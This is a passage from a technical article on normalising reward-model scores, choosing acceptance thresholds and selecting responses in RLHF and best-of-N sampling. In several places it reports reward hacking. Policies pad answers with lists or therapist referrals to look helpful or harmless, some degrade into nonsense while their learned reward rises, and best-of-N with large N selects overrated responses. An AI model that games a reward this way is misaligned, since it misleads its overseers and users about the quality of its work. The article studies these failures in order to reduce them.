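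The table gives the normalised scores in the example. The last three columns show whether these scores stay the same if someone adds a different constant to each prompt's raw scores, multiplies all raw scores by a positive number, or applies any other transformation that preserves their order.

| Method | Prompt A | Prompt B | Shift per prompt | Change of scale | Any order-preserving change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
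| Constant shift | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.5 | No | No | No |
| Pooled mean and standard deviation | 1.46, 1.10, 0.73, 0.37 | −0.37, −0.73, −1.10, −1.46 | No | Yes | No |
| Per-prompt mean | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | Same as A | Yes | No | No |
| Per-prompt mean and standard deviation | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | Same as A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logistic function of the gap | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 | Same as A | Yes | No | No |
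| Logarithm of the same | −0.31, −0.69, −1.31, −2.13 | Same as A | Yes | No | No |
| Rank | 0.88, 0.63, 0.38, 0.13 | Same as A | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Llama 2 formula behaves like pooled normalisation. The logistic function of the gap depends on the scale because it treats score differences as log odds. If extrapolated weights or a change of soft labels doubles the differences, A's best response gets 0.88 instead of 0.73, and the reward flattens out sooner. A developer who uses the logistic function so has more reason than others to check the reward model's calibration.

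### Bounded rewards and reward hacking

Wang and colleagues tested their transformation on Anthropic's data with a small PaLM 2 policy and reward models of 220 million parameters. They trained policies with PPO at many penalty strengths to compare raw and transformed rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often at every divergence, whether judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data or by a prompted PaLM 2 model.

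Policies trained on the transformed scores also relied less on two shortcuts. Those trained on raw scores often wrote lists, which made responses look helpful, or told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, which made responses look harmless. At about the same divergence, the transformation produced fewer very high and very low scores, as the theory predicts.

Neither half of the transformation improved on the raw scores by itself. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as expected, since it doesn't change which policy is best. Taking $\log\sigma(r)$ without a reference did worse.

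Fu and colleagues compared more methods with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy, trained for one epoch with PPO on about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies at the end of the epoch. In the table, the AlpacaEval column gives the length-corrected win rate against the starting model, and the MT-Bench column gives a score out of 10 on a conversation test.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average response length |
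|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Score limited to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of the logistic function of the gap | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Running minimum and maximum, rescaled to 0–1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
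| Logistic function of the gap | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

With raw scores, the learned reward kept rising while the policy's responses deteriorated. One such policy, when asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

Normalising by the running mean and standard deviation failed because the mean rises as the policy finds ways to raise its scores, and higher scores always bring more reward. The limit of one standard deviation has a similar flaw, because the ceiling rises with the mean, but a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score helped. When the three best methods ran for a second epoch, the win rate fell for the running minimum and maximum and for an average of several reward models, but not for the logistic function.

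The results in the table exaggerate how much the logistic function improves the policy, because they come from the end of training, when the raw-score policy had long passed its peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method barely improves the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is to give a developer more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

Part of the gain may also come from a stronger effective penalty for drift, which a developer can get without transforming the scores. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so with the same coefficient, the penalty counts at least four times as much as it does with raw scores. The coefficient was only 0.005, and in separate runs on raw scores a stronger penalty also reduced reward hacking. The experiments of Wang and colleagues are more convincing here because they compared policies at equal divergence.

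Both teams found that centring is essential when the reward is a curved function of the score. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the logistic function of the raw, uncentred score did much worse than the centred version. A single reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

They also found that the predicted probability of beating the reference agreed with DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that. At 0.8, the logistic function still has 64% of its maximum slope, so it slows the policy's progress into the unreliable range but doesn't prevent it.

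On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy collapsed when trained using PPO with raw scores. Applying the logistic function to the scores prevented this. It made little difference for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, which was already stable with raw scores.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO. The Llama policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the logistic function, while the Qwen3 policy did slightly better with raw scores. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic. PPO uses a critic to predict rewards, and large rewards can destabilise it. But GRPO's normalisation also undoes much of the bounding. If four responses score 10, 9, 8 and 7 points above the reference, the logistic function gives them probabilities that all exceed 0.999 and differ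 by less than 0.001. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again to 0.91, 0.68, 0.05 and −1.64. A developer who wants a reward that levels off would therefore need to leave out the division.

### The objection to dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to this division for another reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They study reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. If a prompt is very easy or very hard, nearly all its responses earn the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the prompt extra weight. They call this question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops a separate division by response length, so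 its good results in mathematics don't isolate the effect of either change.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect exactly. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is

$$s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The policy update points from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to $s$ with the division (GRPO) and to $s^2$ without it (Dr. GRPO). With eight responses, $s$ is 0.50 for a prompt of medium difficulty with four correct and 0.33 for a hard prompt with one correct. The first prompt therefore has 1.5 times the influence of the second under GRPO and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO. The division gives hard prompts more relative influence than they have under Dr. GRPO, but still less than prompts of medium difficulty.

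The division also changes the goal of training. Without it, training maximises the average of the policy's success rate $p$. With it, and with large groups of responses, training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. On that scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. A developer who wants the policy to solve new kinds of problem may welcome this, but an improvement from 98% to 99% also counts as much as one from 1% to 2%, which is harder to justify.

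In a simulation, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation had no language model, only a separate adjustable success rate for each of 6,000 prompts, so learning to solve one problem could not affect success on another.

Another reply is that the weighting matters less than the number of prompts that produce no update because their responses are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens for 44% of groups of eight responses in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that the division gave hard prompts about 17% more weight than easy ones when they produced an update, but they did so only 2.1 times per run on average, against 5.3 for easy prompts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that leaving out the unanimous groups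 biases the remaining estimates, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it.

Two experiments with language models favour leaving out the division. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which uses a number puzzle called Countdown, policies generally ended up worse with the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express their uncertainty accurately, and leaving out the division raised its results by 0.06 on average across tasks. Both experiments use narrow tasks, and neither rules out that the division helps on the hardest problems.

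The objection is stronger for learned reward models than for checkable answers. With eight right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. The standard deviation of learned scores has no such lower limit. The third prompt in the example, with its gaps of 0.001, gets a thousand times the weight it would otherwise have relative to A, and the policy learns mostly from noise in the scores. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Subtracting each prompt's mean and then dividing by a common standard deviation removes the offset between prompts and the unit of the scores, but keeps the information about which prompts have clearly better and worse responses.

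### Combining several scorers

Many developers add up the scores of more than one reward model, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but a difference in scale between the models does. Suppose a second scorer gives A's responses −10, 0, 10 and 20, the reverse of the first scorer's order. The sums are −8, 1, 10 and 19, so they follow the second scorer's ranking. If the developer normalises each scorer's results by prompt before adding them, the sums are all 0, which correctly reflects the disagreement. Normalising only the sums would keep the second scorer's ranking.

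Even when the scales are equal, a high score in one respect can make up for a low score in another. Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the second with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The raw scores, measured relative to the reference, add up to 4.4 for both responses. The transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, and this product is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. With $\beta=1$, the transformed rewards therefore raise the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of 1.8. The product is the probability that a response is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

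To test this, they counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed scores did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, in reinforcement learning and in choosing one response from up to 191. The advantage appeared even when the policy had barely moved from its starting point and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so the way of combining the scores seems to have helped by itself. The references replace the weights in setting the balance between the two rewards. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner and shifts the emphasis to harmlessness.

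For Llama 2, Meta selected between the safety and helpfulness scores instead of adding them. It used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It converted the scores to log odds and whitened them only after this selection. The selection rule prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting a low safety score, but it pools scores from two reward models, so a difference in their levels or scales can look like a difference in quality.

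Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among several responses in a way that penalises disagreement between raters. If $R$ is the score that a randomly chosen rater gives a response, its value is

$$V=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. For very small $\lambda$ this is the average score, and for very large $\lambda$ it approaches the lowest. Suppose two raters give one response scores of 1 and 1, and another response scores of 3 and −1. Both average 1, but with $\lambda=1$ their values are 1 and −0.33, so the method chooses the response that the raters agree on. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement and fewer very poor results on their benchmarks, with competitive average quality.

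They point out that adding a constant to all of a response's scores leaves the penalty for disagreement unchanged, which suits reward models whose scores have no fixed zero. This holds only if every rater's scores shift by the same amount. If the two raters are separate reward models and the second one's scores are 4 points higher for this prompt, the first response gets 1 and 5 and the second gets 3 and 3. The values become 1.7 and 3, so the method now chooses the second response instead of the first, although each reward model still ranks the responses in the same order and with the same gap. The scale also matters, since doubling all the scores has the same effect on the choice as doubling $\lambda$. A developer who applies the method to several reward models therefore has to put their scores on a common zero and a common scale first.

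## Learning when a response is good enough

Normalising scores to a common zero doesn't make that zero mean "good enough". Suppose labellers prefer the first of two answers to a medical question 73% of the time because it is easier to read. Both answers may be sound, or both may recommend a dose that the labellers recognised as dangerous. The comparisons are the same in either case, so the scores are the same, and so is the result of any formula applied to them. A developer needs information from outside the comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

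Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. The constant they leave undetermined can even vary at random, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out, so a labeller who is harder to please on some days can still make the same comparisons every day. A reward model's scores may partly reflect acceptability because of its language-model pre-training, as OPRM's scores suggested, but comparison labels don't correct the scores when they misjudge it.

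### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose recording whether responses are good enough while collecting comparisons. Annotators see one or more responses to a prompt and either choose the best or reject them all. Economists call the choice to reject them all an outside option, because a model of what shoppers buy must allow for shoppers who buy nothing.

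Let $v_i$ be the value of response $i$ to a typical annotator, and $C(x)$ the value of rejecting everything, which acts as the standard for prompt $x$. The annotator adds a random error to each value and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

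Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$ and writing $R_i=v_i-C(x)$ gives

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}},\qquad P(\text{reject})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

Rejection now has a utility of 0, and the score of a response is the log odds of choosing it over rejection, $R_i=\log\big(P(i)/P(\text{reject})\big)$.

If two responses score 1 and 0, annotators choose the first 58% of the time, choose the second 21% of the time and reject both 21% of the time. Among annotators who choose a response, 73% choose the first, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 5 to both scores lowers the chance of rejection to 0.2%, and subtracting 5 from both raises it to 98%, but neither changes the 73%. The labels therefore determine the level of the scores as well as the difference between them.

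The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. In the example, choosing the first response pushes its score up with a force of 0.42 and the other's down with a force of 0.21. Rejecting both pushes the scores down with forces of 0.58 and 0.21. Unlike in a Bradley-Terry pair, these forces don't sum to zero, so training also sets the overall level of the scores, which settles where the predicted share of rejections matches the real one.

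An annotator who sees a single response with score $R$ accepts it with probability $\sigma(R)$. A score of 0 therefore means an even chance of acceptance, which is a low standard for many uses. A developer who wants nine annotators in ten to accept a response needs a score of at least 2.2. The model learns only the difference $v_i-C(x)$, so a low score can mean either a poor response or a strict standard.

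The formula assumes that the ratio between two choice probabilities doesn't depend on the other options, which is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Near-identical responses violate this assumption. Suppose annotators would accept a response half the time, so its score should be 0. If they see two copies of it, they will still reject both about half the time and split the remaining choices evenly. To match these probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the model has to give each copy a score of −0.69. Responses from one policy are often alike, so this could make scores too low. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting, and say that tasks with correlated responses need a richer model of the errors.

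*RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that the assumption can fail badly without an outside option. Its reward model picked the preferred response about 70% of the time after training on choices between two responses. After training on choices among four, it did worse than random guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses above GPT-4's, although most simulated annotators favoured GPT-4.

### Why rebalancing moves the zero

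Suppose annotators reject both responses in 20% of cases and choose each of the two in 40%. A developer who is used to training classifiers might resample the data so that each outcome makes up a third. Citing a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman, Rho and Lee show that the model then learns

$$R'_i=R_i+\log\frac{H_i}{Q_i}-\log\frac{H_0}{Q_0},$$

where $Q$ is the true share of an outcome, $H$ its share after resampling, and the subscript 0 stands for rejection. In this example, the added terms come to −0.69. A response with a true score of 0.5 gets −0.19 and fails a threshold of 0, although annotators would usually accept it.

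In Rho and Lee's formula, rebalancing adds the same constant to every score. This shifts the zero but leaves the differences between scores unchanged, although they write that rebalancing also corrupts the scale. A developer who recorded the original shares can subtract the constant. Choosing more hard prompts before annotation doesn't cause this bias, because the choice doesn't depend on the annotators' decisions.

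The extreme case is to discard all the rejections, as NVIDIA did with the "neither response is valid" labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. The remaining comparisons could not set a zero point for the scores. Rho and Lee treat a high share of rejections as a sign that the policy needs improvement, and consider an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sufficient if annotators almost never reject, though it would stop being sufficient if the policy later had to answer harder prompts.

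### The test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method without human annotators. They fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter language model to continue the openings of IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The model then wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, with 0 as the line between acceptable and unacceptable. To simulate an annotator, they added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to the outside option's value of 0, then recorded the option with the highest result as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

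They then compared three ways of using the same reward model, each with up to 32 responses per prompt. The baseline keeps the best of 32. The other two sample up to two batches of 16 and stop early if the best score so far passes a threshold. The "accelerator" uses a threshold of 0, while the "guardrail" uses 0.60 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second. In the table, a response counts as accepted if its score passes the threshold, which is 0 for the baseline.

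| Outcome | Best of 32 | Guardrail | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable but accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |

The guardrail achieves the claimed 70% reduction in false acceptances, from 210 to 63, but it also lowers the share of acceptable responses that pass from 95.4% to 65.7%. Rejecting the same number of responses at random would have left about 134 false acceptances, so the scores do better than chance. The accelerator achieves the 22% gain in speed, cutting the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but makes slightly more false acceptances than the baseline. Neither configuration achieves both headline figures. The paper also reports using 1,000 test prompts, although the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000.

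Because all three methods share one reward model, the test doesn't show that the outside option was necessary. The standard is also the same for every prompt, so a Bradley-Terry model with one threshold, fitted to a few hundred labelled reviews, might have worked as well.

The simulated choices are noisy, since even a response with the top score of 1 is chosen over rejection only 73% of the time. But the noise has exactly the distribution that the model assumes, and the same classifier supplied the labels and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that a small network can recover a zero point when all the assumptions hold. Real annotators may apply different standards to different prompts, disagree with one another and change their minds.

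### Human votes with a "both are bad" button

Chatbot Arena has let its voters reject both responses since April 2023. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to train a network that takes a prompt and predicts a score for each of 130 language models. Its formula for the probability of a "both are bad" vote is the same as Rho and Lee's for rejection. It also has a parameter that allows for ties between acceptable responses, and when this is set to exclude ties, its voting model is identical to Rho and Lee's.

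Frick and colleagues trained on up to 1.5 million votes, which shows that the approach is practical with human data. However, their network doesn't take the responses as input, so it can predict that a language model will probably fail on a prompt, but not whether a particular response is acceptable. They also used the scores to send each prompt to the highest-scoring model, and this router reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the router's success doesn't confirm that the zero point is correct.

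The standard that voters apply has risen over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, where the average share was 17.1%. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an average of about five months between the early and late votes. In Rho and Lee's model, a rise like this is equivalent to lowering both responses' scores by 0.5. A response that scored 0.3 by the earlier standard would score −0.2 by the later one.

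The ranking hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, as expected if the standard is a constant that cancels out in comparisons.

When Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the rise shrank only slightly. Votes from the same network address on the same pair also became harsher, and people who joined later were stricter from their first vote. A network address may cover several people, and it is unclear from the data whether voters raised their standard or noticed more flaws, but either change would shift the zero point that a reward model learns.

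A developer who pools rejections from different years therefore mixes different standards. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not involve a given model and subtracted it from the votes on that model. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The equivalent in reward-model training would be to include the same saved responses in every annotation batch. Removing the drift isn't always right, because users' needs may really have grown, and a developer may want the current standard.

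They also suggest asking annotators for two judgements each time, a forced choice between the responses and a separate verdict on whether they are acceptable. The forced choice would show which response was worse, which the outside option doesn't record when an annotator rejects both.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, shows how far people agree on such verdicts. For each of 395 situations, two annotators marked which of four replies, if any, were acceptable. They could also say they were uncertain, so that a doubtful case did not count as a rejection. They agreed on 88% of the individual replies. At least one annotator rejected all four replies in 46 situations, but both did so in only 20. Decisions to reject all four replies may therefore be much less reliable than judgements of individual replies.

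### Other sources of a zero point

Developers can obtain a zero point in other ways, which differ in whether the standard changes with the prompt and in who sets it.

| Source | What the zero means | Does the standard vary with the prompt? | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | Annotators accept the response half the time | Yes, as annotators see fit | The annotators |
| Absolute ratings | A chosen point on the rating scale | Only through the raters' interpretation | The authors of the instructions, and the raters |
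| Pass/fail labels | An even chance of passing | Yes, if each prompt has its own criteria | The author of the criteria or answer key |
| Fixed reference answer | As good as the reference | Yes, with the reference | The writer of the reference |
| Threshold from human judgements | The chosen cut-off | No, if one threshold covers all prompts | The people who judged the sample |

Whether the standard should vary depends on the use. Rho and Lee argue that a factual question calls for a stricter standard than a creative one, and the outside option lets annotators apply it. But annotators may also expect less on hard problems and accept partly wrong proofs, which they would reject for easy problems. A fixed standard of correctness is safer for a filter that selects training data.

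Even when people provide all the labels, it matters whose standard of acceptability the model learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many people doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on how the developer samples and combines their judgements. The same is true of acceptability. If 60% of annotators accept a response and 40% reject it, its score is 0.41, and it passes a threshold of 0 even if the 40% are the only ones with the expertise to spot a serious error.

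**Absolute ratings** such as HelpSteer2's provide a zero point once the developer decides which rating is good enough, but annotators may not use the scale as intended. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask research questions, more than 85% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were either 1 or 5, so the annotators were in effect giving pass/fail labels.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both an average value $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, to represent disagreement between people. Comparisons between responses don't determine the zero or the unit of these values, but coarse labels can. They prove that knowing how often a response exceeds each of two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, is enough to determine both. For instance, suppose the thresholds are −1 and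 1, and a response exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If its values are normally distributed, their average must be 1 and their standard deviation 2.

The proof assumes the meaning of the thresholds. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues placed the thresholds at quantiles of another reward model's scores or of judges' ratings. A response above the upper threshold is therefore among the best in the training data according to that model or those judges, but it may still be unacceptable.

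Pass/fail labels are clearest where a program can check the answer. When a model may decline to answer, the rewards determine how sure it must be before answering. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the user requests a confidence threshold $\tau$. A correct answer receives a reward of $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$, and declining 0, so the expected reward for answering is positive only if the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau=0.85$, a model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would receive −0.05 on average.

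*TIAR* (2026) notes that the common rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining fix this threshold at 50% for every question. It objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult, and proposes a reward for declining that depends on how often the model's sampled answers are correct. But difficulty already lowers the chance of a correct answer, so the threshold doesn't need to account for it too. The threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be, and a reward for correctness contains no information about that unless someone supplies it.

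**A fixed reference answer** gives each prompt its own zero through the formulas under normalisation. That zero marks the threshold of acceptability only if the reference is itself just good enough. In the dataset described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of the 5,386 pairs. Such answers show what experts want, but a model's response can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. If a developer instead picks a reference that annotators accept half the time, the gap between a response's score and the reference's score measures the same thing as Rho and Lee's score.

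**A threshold from human judgements** is the easiest addition to an existing reward model. People mark a sample of scored responses as acceptable or not, and the developer picks the score that best separates the two groups. This works only if a score means roughly the same for every prompt. In the example from the previous section, the responses to prompt A score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and those to prompt B score −3, −4, −5 and −6. Suppose people accept the best two responses to each prompt. A threshold of 0.5 is then right for A but rejects every response to B, and lowering it to −4.5 makes it right for B but accepts every response to A.

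Setting the threshold by a target rejection rate, without human judgements, doesn't establish which responses are good enough. A rule that rejects the lowest-scoring 20% of responses does so whether the policy is excellent or poor. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a model should abandon a line of reasoning, similarly notes that a threshold chosen for its abstention rate corresponds to a known chance of success only if the estimated values are well calibrated.

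## Rules for accepting and rejecting responses

An acceptance rule turns scores into a decision about whether to keep a response, show it to someone or train on it. Rules differ in which properties of the scores they depend on and in how easily they accept an overrated response. The examples below again use a prompt whose four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1.

### Keeping the best of several responses

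Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which here is 2. It uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. It always returns a response, so if all four are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer.

A larger N gives the policy more chances to produce a good response, but it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 problems from each of two mathematics collections. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, raising N from 8 to 64 increased accuracy from 42.5% to 57.0%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same increase raised the average score of the chosen responses from 4.84 to 7.41, but accuracy fell from 19.5% to 16.0%. The higher scores therefore brought no benefit on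 MATH, though a loss of seven problems is too small to show that they did harm.

The same model solved 27.5% of the MATH problems without selection, which makes best-of-N look much worse. But those unselected responses had an average score of 6.19, higher than the best of eight. This should not happen if both sets were sampled with the same settings, so different settings may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

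Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, tested larger values of N on 500 MATH problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Accuracy was 71.4% at N = 32 and 69.8% at N = 512. They describe this as reward hacking, though the drop is only eight problems. The choice of reward model affected accuracy far more. At N = 24, accuracy ranged from 62.6% with the weakest of four reward models to 76.8% with the strongest. Accuracy with a single response was 63.6%.

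### When best-of-N is optimal

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because they measure success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the average true reward of the chosen response. They assume that the reward model's scores have a typical error of $\varepsilon$ (the root mean square) on the policy's own responses. They also need a measure of coverage, $C$, which says how much more likely a better policy is to produce its responses than the current policy is. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most

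$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The term $C/N$ shrinks as sampling finds better responses, while $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ grows as it finds more overrated ones. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum falls from 0.37 at N = 32 to 0.19 at N = 160, then rises to 0.33 at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the actual shortfall also grows with N in some cases. They also prove that even the best choice of N can leave a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ when another rule could achieve one proportional to $\varepsilon$. Best-of-N matches the best possible rate if the better policy makes no response far more likely than the current policy does.

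In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a random response from the starting policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical responses in the wrong order. Both measures depend only on order, as best-of-N does. Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block argue that win rates are closer to practice, because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

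The results are compatible because a rare, disastrously bad response can greatly lower the average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate. A developer who worries about rare disasters should therefore give more weight to the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

The win-rate guarantee is too loose to use for choosing N, so developers still have to find N by experiment. The guarantee's error term is $N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. If the model orders 80% of pairs correctly, this term already exceeds 1 at N = 4, ignoring any constant factor, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

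Best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking if N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant. It samples N responses and returns a random one from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With $M=16$, it picks one of the top two out of 32, or one of the top 100 out of 1,600. Sampling more responses locates the top sixteenth more precisely without making the selection stricter, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

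### Accepting responses at random

Another rule samples responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score:

$$a(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score any response to the prompt can get. Statistical rejection sampling uses this rule to build training data. With $\beta=1$ and $r_{\max}=2$, the four responses in the example have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05.

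The policy $\pi$ produces response $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, so the chance that a draw produces $y$ and the rule accepts it is $\pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$. Dividing by the total chance of acceptance gives the distribution of accepted responses:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')-r_{\max})/\beta}}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

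The factor containing $r_{\max}$ cancels, leaving the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. The rule therefore samples from that policy without training it. If the four responses are equally likely to begin with, they make up 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of accepted responses.

Like that kind of reinforcement learning, the rule depends on the differences between scores and needs no fixed zero, as long as $r_{\max}$ is set separately for each prompt. If a developer uses $r_{\max}=2$ for another prompt whose responses score −3, −4, −5 and −6, the accepted responses still have the right distribution, but finding one takes about 380 draws on average instead of 2.6. Setting $r_{\max}$ too low distorts the distribution. With $r_{\max}=1$ in the original example, the rule always accepts the responses that score 2 and 1, so it no longer accepts the better one more often.

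Huang and colleagues point out that the exponential can multiply a response's probability enormously. They propose a rule called inference-time pessimism, in which the chance of acceptance rises in a straight line with the score. It is proportional to $r-\lambda$ for scores above a cut-off $\lambda$ and zero below it. The rule estimates $\lambda$ separately for each prompt by solving

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(\frac{r_i-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right)=1.$$

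For the four responses and $\beta=1$, $\lambda$ is −0.33, and their shares of the accepted responses are 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%. The cut-off moves with the scores, so the rule accepts one of the better-scoring responses even if all of them are bad.

The rules differ most clearly on a rare response that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose the policy produces a certain bad response once in 1,000 draws, and the reward model gives it a score of 20 and every other response a score of 0.

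| Rule | What it needs from the scores | Chance of returning the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | Order within the prompt | 3.2% |
| Best of 1,000 | Order within the prompt | 63% |
| Random choice from the top sixteenth | Order within the prompt | 1.6% |
| Exponential acceptance, $\beta=1$ | Differences within the prompt | Almost 100% |
| Linear acceptance, $\beta=1$ | Differences within the prompt | 2.1% |

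Raising $\beta$ to 5 would reduce the exponential rule's figure to about 5%, but it would also weaken the rule's preference for ordinary good responses over ordinary bad ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their own rule didn't decline. Sriraman and Block reply that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments or needed fewer samples. They also prove that the linear rule can have a much lower win rate than their own variant.

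### How false acceptances accumulate

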